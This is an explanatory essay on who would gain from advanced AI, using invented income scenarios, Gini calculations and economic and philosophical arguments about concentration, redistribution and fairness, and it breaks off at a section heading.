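# Judging whether the benefits of advanced AI are fairly shared

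## The question, its terms and three example outcomes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including physical work through robots. If companies or states build it, the world economy goes through a transition in which AI turns from a tool workers use into the main producer of goods, services and research. Much of the writing on AGI concerns catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control. In a smaller body of work, philosophers, economists and lawyers assume that the world avoids catastrophe and ask who then receives the gains.

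Suppose the transition goes well in that narrow sense, and AI has not killed or subjugated anyone. Laboratories and factories with almost no staff produce more food, medicine and housing than any earlier economy did. A few companies own the machines, a small group of shareholders owns the companies, and most other people live on whatever the shareholders, or the governments that tax them, pass on. Does this count as success?

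O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, call a future of this sort "highly undesirable", partly because all of humanity will have borne the risks of the technology while very few people collect the profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, recall science-fiction cities where the rich live in towers above people who can barely afford necessities. They set aside the force that rulers would need to keep order there. They still see a moral question in why so much wealth goes unshared, even if those at the bottom suffer no extreme hardship. They acknowledge that opponents may reply that inventors acquire a special right to the rewards of what they make. A defender of the outcome can add that it need not leave anyone poorer than before.

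### Where the demand for broad benefit comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the demand its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. Under his "common good principle", people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in service of widely shared moral ideals. A firm could still pay its shareholders as usual up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distribute only the excess to everyone. That suggestion later developed into the Windfall Clause, a company's advance promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. Bostrom conceded that the common good principle was vague and would need to be made into verifiable requirements.

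The argument for stating the principle early is that nobody yet knows who stands to benefit most. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he thought parties would gain from starting to cooperate before they knew this, though few yet saw the project as important. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, made the same point to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He said that some person, company or nation will have advanced AI first, and that the purpose of a principle is to declare beforehand that it is "not a private good". He said the expectation has to be in place before anyone has "a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

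AI companies have since described their intentions in similar language. OpenAI writes in its charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and commits to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) names universal prosperity as one of five principles, meaning a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), set the goal of a personal AGI for every person on Earth. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who would call it "a failure" if a handful of West Coast companies took most of the value, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach "all of humanity, ideally".

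These sentences specify no amount and no rule of division, and small differences in wording matter. Altman and Pachocki write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, make the stronger argument that everyone has a claim to benefit materially, in goods or services they are able to enjoy. By their count, two billion people have no internet access, and offering such people a personal AGI might give them a formal opportunity but no benefit. Cullen O'Keefe, the lawyer who led the Windfall Clause project, admitted in a 2019 talk that the project's own goal of distributing the gains "optimally" was underdefined, because it raises deep questions of moral and political philosophy.

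### Three invented outcomes

The three outcomes below use simple, invented numbers to make the disagreement easier to see. They are not forecasts. Each shows what 10 billion people receive in one year, after any taxes and transfers.

| | World income | Who receives what | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: high floor, few owners | $1,000 trillion | One million owners average about $700 million; everyone else gets $30,000 | $100,000 |
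| Case B: equal and poorer | $200 trillion | Everyone gets $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Case C: one rich nation | $1,000 trillion | 500 million citizens of one country get about $1.77 million each; the other 9.5 billion people get $12,000 each | $100,000 |

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites world output of $128 trillion in 2017, adjusted for price differences between countries, or about $17,000 per person. Case B is therefore close to the world of 2017 with everything split evenly. Cases A and C are nearly eight times as rich as that world, yet most people in Case C receive less than the 2017 average. Still, $12,000 a year is about eleven times the $3-a-day line, below which one person in ten now lives, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. None of the three cases contains extreme poverty, so the question of how benefits are shared stays separate from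 the question of survival.

Even the poorest person in Case A has more than anyone in Case B. Moving from B to C makes 500 million people much richer and costs each of the other 9.5 billion $8,000 a year. OpenAI could fairly say that AGI had benefited all of humanity in Case A, since the lowest income there is well above the 2017 average. But Case A would be harder to reconcile with Altman and Pachocki's hope that no small number of institutions will control "most of the upside", because one person in ten thousand receives 70 percent of all income.

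### What there is to share, and among whom

The table shows only income, the easiest benefit to count. It leaves out ownership of capital, meaning the assets that produce income. Two versions of Case A could have identical incomes but different ownership. In one, the $30,000 is a public payment, while in the other each person owns a small holding of shares that yields $30,000 a year. People in the second version could also sell their shares, bequeath them and perhaps vote with them.

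Access to AI is a third benefit, but wider access is not always better. Seger and colleagues explain that "democratising" AI can mean sharing its use, its development, its profits or its governance. They give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running it, and someone could use it to design toxins for chemical weapons. A designated user could instead operate the tool under restrictions, and the medicines could still go to anyone in need.

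Health and length of life can also depend on more than money. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps that could save mothers and infants in complicated births. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations. Forceps became standard practice only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar device in 1723. A tax on the Chamberlens' fees would have done little for the women who died in the meantime. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every manufacturer use its three-point seat belt without royalties. The stakes could be higher with advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that, not long after superintelligence, technology would stop ageing from limiting human lifespan. In Case A, whether $30,000 a year was enough to buy that treatment might matter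 more to most people than how much the owners had.

The last benefit is a say in decisions. The numbers in Case B are compatible with a single ruler who gives each person $20,000 and consults none of them. O'Keefe treats control of AGI as a separate matter from its benefits, and the Windfall Clause deals only with the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues offer a reason to care about both. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. A say in decisions can also conflict with the other benefits. Seger and colleagues point out that if a public votes to restrict access to certain AI systems, it has more control over AI, but fewer of its members can help develop it.

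The verdict also depends on which groups are compared. In Case C every country is perfectly equal internally, so someone who cares only about fairness among fellow citizens would have no objection. If the million owners in Case A are spread across all countries in proportion to population, every country has the same average income of $100,000, and someone who compares only countries sees no inequality. The choice of group also matters when judging policies, because a government that taxes AI profits will mostly spend the money on its own citizens.

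The table covers a single year, so it leaves out the effects on later generations. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once AI can fully replace labour, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs, unless there is strong redistribution. A child born into a $30,000 family in Case A might then have no way to become an owner. The three cases also count only humans, while Bostrom and colleagues would include digital minds if any turn out to have moral status.

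### Floor, capital share and Gini coefficient

A floor is a guaranteed minimum level of income or services. In the three cases, the lowest income serves as a floor, assuming it is secure from year to year. The share of output needed to fund a floor depends on the size of the economy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a floor of $40,000 a year for everyone, plus advanced healthcare and other services. They calculate that the cash would take 5 percent of world output once output reached about $6,000 trillion. In Case A's smaller economy, 5 percent of output would give each of 10 billion people $5,000, and the $30,000 floor takes 30 percent.

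The capital share is the part of all income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers as pay. According to Trammell, it has moved between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries, and he expects it to approach 100 percent once machines no longer need workers beside them. The danger to equality comes from a high capital share combined with concentrated ownership, and neither is enough alone. If every person held an equal stake in every company, the capital share could be 100 percent and incomes would still match those in Case B. Concentrated ownership has little effect on incomes when the asset earns little. Trammell notes that two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, with almost no effect on overall inequality.

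The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the fraction of total income that each fraction of the population receives, counting up from the poorest. Under perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the incomes, the further it falls below that line. Our World in Data defines the Gini as the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal.

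When a population consists of two groups, with equal incomes inside each, there is a shortcut. Call the richer group's share of the population *p* and its share of income *s*. The Lorenz curve is then two straight lines that meet at the point (1 − *p*, 1 − *s*). The area under them is a triangle of (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/2 plus a trapezoid of *p*(2 − *s*)/2, which together come to (1 − *s* + *p*)/2. Subtract that from the ½ under the diagonal, divide by ½, and what remains is

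Gini = *s* − *p*,

the top group's income share minus its population share.

- Case A: the owners have 70 percent of income and make up 0.01 percent of people, so the Gini is 0.70 − 0.0001, or about 0.70.
- Case B: there is no richer group, and the Gini is 0.
- Case C: the rich nation has 88.6 percent of income and 5 percent of people, so the Gini is 0.886 − 0.05, or about 0.84.

The shortcut is not exact in Case A because $700 million is only the owners' average, but even the most unequal split among them would add less than 0.0001.

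For comparison, Trammell gives American Ginis of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded shares, so a Gini is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Cases A and C both exceed it, though the comparison is rough because they describe the whole world.

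The Gini also does not measure how much people have in absolute terms, so Case B scores best although everyone in it is poorer than the poorest person in Case A. It does not track the gap between top and bottom either. An owner in Case A receives on average about 23,000 times what other people get, and a citizen of the rich nation in Case C about 150 times what outsiders get, but Case C has the higher Gini because its poorer group holds a much smaller share of the total.

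### Fairness for its own sake and for its effects

People may object to Case A for different reasons. They may value fairness for itself, and think a very unequal outcome is worse than a more equal one even if the inequality has no further effects, or they may value it for its effects, and think inequality is bad because it leads to things like unrest. In *The Windfall Clause*, the longer report on the proposal, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) separate these reasons. They note that many moral philosophers and a large part of the public find extreme inequality objectionable in itself. They also give reasons that don't depend on that view. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Anger at inequality can bring political instability, which can lead to crime, violence or economic decline. Concentrated wealth can also concentrate political power, perhaps for a long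 time.

We can find out which reason someone relies on by supposing the effect is gone and checking whether they still object. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without wider public support. If Case A had such a system, and it worked so well that no one ever rioted, a person who wanted sharing only to keep the peace would have no reason to ask for more, and might even accept a lower floor. Someone who thinks the gap is wrong in itself would still object. The argument from stability weakens in the same way in Case C if the rich nation can defend its borders cheaply.

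The two reasons also need different evidence. Whether unequal societies break down is a question for history and political science, and the answer could change when machines do the policing. Deciding whether inequality is bad in itself takes moral argument, and findings about riots won't settle it. An assessor who treats the two reasons as one may count an outcome as fair just because it is peaceful.

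### The order of the judgement

The first step is to estimate who would gain if nobody intervened, because there is little to correct if ordinary markets would spread the gains anyway. The second is to choose a standard of fairness: whether it is sufficient that everyone has enough, whether gains to the worst off count for more, or whether gaps are bad in themselves. That standard helps to judge whether plenty for everyone excuses gaps as wide as Case A's. The next step is to weigh the claims of people who already own property and shares when the transition begins, and those of people in poorer countries. A further step is to ask whether sharing the gains would slow races between companies and between states, and whether it would protect democracy.

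Examining the schemes on offer is useful only after these steps, because a scheme can pass or fail only against a standard. The same payment of $30,000 a year may pass under one standard and fail under another. The first things to examine are companies' promises to share extreme profits and who owns and controls those companies. Public ownership and payments to citizens come next, followed by the channels through which benefits might reach other countries. The last step is to say what would count as a fair transition.

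## Estimating who gains if nothing is done

Estimating who would gain by default means asking what would happen under roughly today's property laws, with no large increase in redistribution. Economists disagree mainly about whether production would still need human workers and whether competition would pass AI's gains on to buyers through low prices. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the Stanford economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the gains would be extremely concentrated.

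Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns on their savings. In his account, only heavy taxes or shocks such as large wars or spendthrift heirs reverse this. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past but will be right about the future.

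### Why more capital used to help workers

A carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As hammers become more plentiful, their owners have to rent them out for less, while carpenters, now relatively scarce, can charge more. Rich people who accumulated capital therefore lowered the return on it and raised wages, which limited inequality.

The strength of this effect depends on how easily machines replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, σ is 0.5. In the standard model, where σ is constant and each input earns what it adds to output,

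capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ),

with *c* a constant. Suppose owners start with a third of all income, so that capital earns half as much as labour, and capital per worker then quadruples. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, capital earns only an eighth as much as labour, and the capital share drops to 11 percent. With σ = 2 the exponent is ½, the two incomes become equal, and the capital share rises to 50 percent.

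Most evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that firmly supports this, at least for the American economy. They also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour. If machines could already stand in for people, a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 percent more efficient as from doing the same for the workers, so engineers would have concentrated on improving machines.

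### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages might even be high. But robots could build and run more robots, so a shortage of workers would no longer hold down the return on capital, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

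Much depends on whether AI can do every task. If people were still needed for even a few important ones, demand for those would grow sharply as everything else became cheap, and labour's share of income might rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why labour-intensive services such as live music become relatively more expensive as factories become more productive.

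Once nearly all income comes from capital, people's incomes will depend almost entirely on how much capital they own. If every American kept their present share of national wealth, and all wealth earned the same rate of return, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the current wealth Gini. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to go higher, because the capital poorer people own would gain less from automation. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and houses don't help build robots. The land under them adds little, since the price of a typical American home would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares should do far better. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the bottom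 half own 1 percent. Even if each group split its holdings evenly, that would give a Gini of 0.9, and stakes in private AI companies belong to fewer people still. Trammell and Patel's illustrative Gini for income after full automation is 0.95, far above South Africa's record of 0.63.

If the whole world reached 0.95, most people would be much worse off than in Case A. A tiny group of owners would receive about 95 percent of the $1,000 trillion, leaving $50 trillion, or $5,000 for each of 10 billion people. The $30,000 floor in Case A costs six times as much. Case A therefore includes a lot of sharing, through taxes, gifts or wider ownership.

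### When inequality freezes and when it keeps growing

Inequality would stay at this high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. All fortunes would grow at the same rate, so their ranking would never change.

Trammell and Patel doubt that everyone would save at the same rate and earn the same returns. The rich have historically saved more, and small differences compound. If one fortune grows 2 percent a year faster than another, the ratio between them rises about sevenfold in a century. Large investors can also buy into companies that ordinary savers cannot. In the United States, private firms held 8 percent of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today, partly because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. Extreme inequality could raise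 the private share further, since a company has little reason to list on the stock market if a few people own nearly all the money it might raise.

New businesses have displaced old fortunes by making their founders rich, but that would end once AI systems founded the businesses. Wages also let young people save. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on what the parents owned and how much of it they passed on, and a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the principal.

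The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that the distribution would stay frozen. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to a similar argument, he calls it pretty likely that governments would step in, because voters who tolerate fortunes today might be less generous towards immortal, unemployed plutocrats. He also thinks the largest gap might be between generations. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, a person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. People who lived through the transition, including poor people who saved a little, could end up vastly richer than anyone born afterwards. No economy has come near that rate of return, but a lower one would have the same effect more slowly.

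### Why poorer countries could stop catching up

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. They had many workers and few machines, and could raise output quickly by importing equipment and methods developed elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once factories need no workers, since cheap labour would no longer attract investment. Income per person in each country would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. A few countries could do better because they have energy or minerals, and American firms already build data centres in the Gulf for this reason. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of the natural wealth in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

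Poor countries could become worse off long before full automation. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a country that owns no capital and exports simple goods, such as textiles, made by unskilled workers. World output is *Y* = *K*^α *L*^(1 − α), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, and workers receive the share 1 − α. A labour-saving invention raises α. If *k* is capital per worker, output per worker is *k*^α and the wage is (1 − α)*k*^α. Firms profit from adopting the invention when *k* is above 1, but the wage falls unless *k* exceeds e^(1/(1 − α)).

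If *k* = 2 and α rises from one third to one half, output per worker grows by 12 percent, from 1.26 to 1.41, while the wage falls by 16 percent, from 0.84 to 0.71. The textile exporter becomes poorer in absolute terms even though the world becomes richer. The exporter's government cannot fix this by taxing the winners, because they live in other countries.

Over a longer period, the model's predictions are better for workers, because more productive machines encourage owners to accumulate more of them, which pushes wages back up. Workers end up better off if labour is the only input that people cannot accumulate. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take the gains, and workers can lose permanently. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that poorer countries' catch-up with richer ones could be "arrested, perhaps even reversed". They also think the few countries that lead in AI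 might collect most of the profits and become "superstar countries". China may already have changed enough to be among the winners.

Case C would require more than an end to catch-up by poorer countries. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and roughly a quarter of its output at market prices, so its income per person is about eight times the average elsewhere. In Case C the ratio is about 150. That would require one country to pull ahead of all the others for a long time, or to keep nearly all the profits of AI within its borders.

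### How AI's gains are spread now

Official projections mostly concern AI like today's, well short of full automation, and they point towards wider gaps between countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual, Kido and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund estimate in *The Global Impact of AI* that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation in poor countries would narrow the difference but not close it. The United Nations Development Programme (2025) warned in *The Next Great Divergence*, its report on Asia and the Pacific, that AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries.

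AI use is already fairly widespread. Microsoft's latest report on the share of working-age people who use generative AI covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 18.8 percent worldwide, 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap between North and South had widened again, but the North's rate was still less than twice the South's, a much smaller difference than the one in incomes. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, ranked only 21st, at 33 percent, far behind Singapore's 64.3 percent.

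Computing power is much more concentrated. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in November 2025 that the United States and China together hosted 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, but the two are far from equal. One of China's largest AI sites, Huawei's in Horinger, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, follow other researchers and divide the world into a "Compute North" that controls the chips and a "Compute South" that has to rent them. The leading model companies are also mostly in the United States and China, with smaller ones elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

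Company value is concentrated in the same places. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, noted in its *Technology and Innovation Report* that Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth around $3 trillion, close to the yearly output of all of Africa. Where a company is based is an imperfect guide to who gains, since pension funds and governments abroad own some of the shares, but few of those investors are in poor countries.

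Low-income countries can benefit from AI without building large models. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends cheap, task-specific "small AI" adapted to local languages and needs, and lists weak electricity, connectivity and skills among the main obstacles. A country could make progress on these ordinary development problems without owning any data centres.

### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

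In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make workers easier to replace, and that the capital share could then rise a long way, but he denies that this takes it to 100 percent. It could reach 100 percent if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task in the economy (an infinite σ), or if σ exceeded 1 while capital grew without limit relative to labour. In the formula above, with σ = 2 and a starting share of one third, capital per worker would have to grow ten-thousandfold before the capital share reached 98 percent.

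Albrecht then asks whether people would keep building capital for that long. He estimates that savers want a return of 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting, and they also need to recover the value their machines lose. AI hardware loses value quickly, because next year's model makes this year's obsolete. If it loses 30 percent a year and savers want 3 percent, each new machine must earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 60, 70 or 80 percent, with workers still earning the rest. He adds that workers in such an economy would bear part of any tax on capital through lower wages, because savers would respond by building fewer machines.

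Albrecht's hurdle is real, but obsolescence may be a smaller obstacle than it appears. This year's chip loses value because next year the same money buys a better one, so the same savings also add more machine power each year. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent. Nobody can yet measure what either obsolescence or interest rates would be in such an economy. Albrecht's point about timing is more secure. Even an economy headed for full automation could pass through decades in which workers still matter, and wages could rise or fall a great deal in that time.

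### Work that people want people to do

Customers may prefer a human teacher, nurse, priest or musician even when a machine is cheaper. Trammell and Patel answer that full automation can leave some jobs in place, as long as buyers find the machine version a good enough substitute that spending does not move quickly to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. The disagreement is therefore about tastes. If people spend a growing share of their money on other people's time as they get richer, labour keeps a large share of income.

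In Case A, the owners receive $700 trillion a year. If they spent 30 percent of that on human work, it would come to $21,000 for every other person on Earth. If they instead saved nine tenths of their income and spent 30 percent of the rest on human work, it would come to $2,100. A strong taste for human service helps workers only to the extent that the rich spend their money, and Trammell and Patel argue that the biggest fortunes will end up with the people who spend least.

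AI can also make workers more valuable by helping them. Korinek and Stiglitz compare such tools to the microscope, which let people see what they could not see before. They note that most jobs combine several tasks, so a doctor who hands part of the diagnosis to AI may spend more time explaining it to patients. They still consider a lasting fall in demand for unskilled labour a serious possibility.

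### Gains that reach people through low prices

A company that invents something useful rarely keeps much of the value it creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to buyers, because rivals copied the inventions and prices fell. If AI follows this pattern, its makers will receive only a small share of the gains.

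AI prices are falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost drops about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about $0.30 a question for OpenAI's o3 model to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost of DNA sequencing, one of the fastest-falling before AI, came down only a quarter as fast.

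How fast prices fall also affects profits. The price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a short time before competition removes it. Free models also push prices down. The best open models that run on a home computer trail the leading ones by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so a company cannot keep its advantage for long unless it releases a better model.

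The 13-fold figure is uncertain. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, commenting on the 2026 article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the price drop may come from a subsidy that will end. Benchmarks also leave out the retries and human checking that real work requires.

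Low prices help some groups more than others. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, observes that the price of a digital good can approach zero while its benefit remains immense. A nearly free medical adviser, for example, would matter most to people who cannot now see a doctor. But people need some income to buy even cheap goods. If prices fall tenfold, $3,000 buys what $30,000 buys now, while someone with no wage and no assets still cannot afford food. Some things, such as well-located land, may not get cheaper.

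Nordhaus's estimate also covers only the extra profit that inventors earn above the normal return on capital. In a fully automated economy, competition could eliminate this extra profit and owners of capital would still receive all the income, because there would be no wages. His finding is therefore good evidence that AI developers will struggle to keep most of the value they create, but much weaker evidence against gains concentrating among owners of capital in general. As Trammell and Patel note, railway builders kept little of the growth they made possible, but the profits went to owners of things that railways made more valuable. The AI developer Anthropic already passes a great deal of money to such owners. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

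### Signs to watch

| Sign | Recent reading | Would support concentration | Would support wider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | 20 to 40 percent in the past; up to 44 percent recently in US business outside farming (Trammell) | It keeps rising as capital per worker grows | It levels off or falls |
| Growth in the richest economies | Roughly steady for centuries (Trammell) | It speeds up as machines build machines | It stays near past rates |
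| Cost of a given AI performance | Falls about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye) | The fall stops while profits rise | The fall continues and open models stay close behind |
| Private firms' share of US corporate capital | 19 percent, up from 8 percent in 2000 (Trammell) | It goes on rising | Small savers gain access to the same investments |
| AI use in the North and the South | 28.8 and 16.2 percent, and widening (凤凰网) | The gap keeps growing | The South catches up |
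| Growth in the poorest countries | Faster than in the richest, on average, for 75 years (Trammell) | It drops below that of rich countries | It stays above |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. The capital share can rise because unions weaken or monopolies grow, even if machines are no better at replacing people. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any large listed technology company. But these figures count only the companies' own staff, not the people who make their chips and build their data centres.

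Wage trends can make workers' prospects look better or worse than they are. One study that Ruan reviews found that workers took up chatbots rapidly in the first years with little effect on their earnings or hours, but this could happen whether or not workers eventually share in the gains from AI. A long stagnation in wages would not prove that full automation had arrived either. Irwin and colleagues note that British wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker grew quickly, and industrial workers later shared in the gains.

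A more direct test is whether capital can reproduce itself without people, a question Trammell discusses in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation. Statisticians could estimate how much human work, including suppliers' work, goes into a dollar's worth of new robots, chips and power plants. As long as that amount stays large, accumulating capital will keep causing a shortage of workers, which should raise wages. If the amount of work heads towards zero, the shortage that has limited capital's share of income is disappearing, and that share should start to rise soon afterwards.

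## Choosing a standard: enough, priority or equality

Whether the concentration that Trammell and Patel expect would be unjust, or only unequal, depends on the standard an assessor applies. Philosophers call the main candidates the equality view (gaps are bad in themselves), the priority view (gains to the worse off count for more) and the sufficiency view (what matters is that everyone has enough). Each has gained supporters partly because of problems with the others.

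### Equality and levelling down

Equality can mean only that the same rule applies to everybody. In *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), the American philosopher Larry Temkin points out that a rule making all blondes rich and all brunettes paupers is equal in this sense. He instead defends equality in how people's lives go. He thinks it unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

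The best-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake is the levelling-down objection, named by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) illustrates it by comparing an outcome in which everyone has a welfare score of 9 with one in which half the people score 99 and half score 100. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must consider the first outcome better in one respect, although it is far worse for everyone. Cases A and B pose the same problem, since a move from A to B would cost everyone at least $10,000 a year.

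Temkin replies that the levelled-down outcome is better in one respect but worse overall, because equality is only one value among several. He also rejects the assumption that an outcome cannot be worse in any way if it is worse for nobody. For example, if we use up the world's resources, our choices also change which children are born, so the poorer people of the future could not complain that we had harmed them, but most of us would still think we had done wrong. Crisp answers with a narrower rule that when the same people will exist whatever we choose, a feature that benefits nobody and harms someone cannot count in an outcome's favour. He also suspects that the ideal of relative fairness grew out of envy, but he offers this only as a hypothesis, and the ideal could be right even if it did.

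The words "through no fault of their own" make Temkin's view a form of luck egalitarianism, which condemns gaps that come from bad luck but may allow those that come from people's choices. G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 that egalitarians should aim to eliminate involuntary disadvantage. By this test, Case C looks especially bad, because hardly anyone chooses their country of birth. Whether Case A is fair depends on whether the owners saved for their shares or inherited them. Even Case B may fail, since someone who needs expensive medical care is worse off on $20,000 than a healthy neighbour.

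The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejected this approach in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), arguing that luck egalitarians would abandon people who had made one bad choice, such as an uninsured driver hurt in a crash he caused, and would insult the unlucky by compensating them out of pity. For her, equality is a relation between citizens in which nobody dominates or humiliates anyone else, and everyone has the means to take part in public life. Whether Case A meets this standard depends on what the owners can do to other people with their money, so income figures alone are not enough to judge it.

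Arneson (2014) doubts that relations of social equality are valuable in themselves. He suggests that social equality has "earned a halo" without anyone showing that it is valuable beyond its good effects, and he asks its defenders to explain which social inequalities are bad in themselves, and why.

### Priority for the worse off

Parfit proposed the priority view to keep the egalitarian's concern for the poor without seeing any value in levelling down. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. A poor person's claim likewise depends on how badly off that person is, whatever others have, so making the rich poorer achieves nothing in itself.

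It is harder to decide how much extra weight the worse off should get. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave an extreme answer, the difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He meant it for a society's basic institutions, and only after they had secured equal liberties and fair opportunity. Case A has the highest minimum of the three cases, but that alone doesn't satisfy the difference principle. Redistributing a tenth of the owners' income would give everyone else another $7,000 a year. The principle lets the owners keep that tenth only if taking it would shrink the economy so much that the poorest ended up with less.

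Crisp objects that giving absolute priority to the worst off lets a tiny benefit to one person outweigh enormous benefits to many. He imagines one person in serious pain and a thousand others in pain almost as bad. Absolute priority would mean giving the first person a chocolate, even if we could cure the other thousand instead.

We could also weigh the size of the benefit and the number of people, but then the sum can wrongly favour small benefits to many well-off people over large benefits to a few badly-off people. In Crisp's illustration, a one-point gain counts for 100 when it goes to someone with a welfare score of 1, and the weight falls by one with each step up. Relieving the agony of ten people, which lifts each from 1 to 51, counts for 37,750. Giving a very good chocolate to 15,000 people, which lifts each from 98 to 99, counts for 45,000.

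A prioritarian could reply by giving less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are well off. Crisp answers with his Beverly Hills case, in which we can give fine wine either to ten rich people or to 10,000 super-rich ones. He finds it absurd to favor the ten because they are slightly less rich, and concludes that priority stops once people are doing well enough. A prioritarian can still say that some priority remains above that level, but too little for anyone to notice intuitively.

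### Enough, and how much is enough

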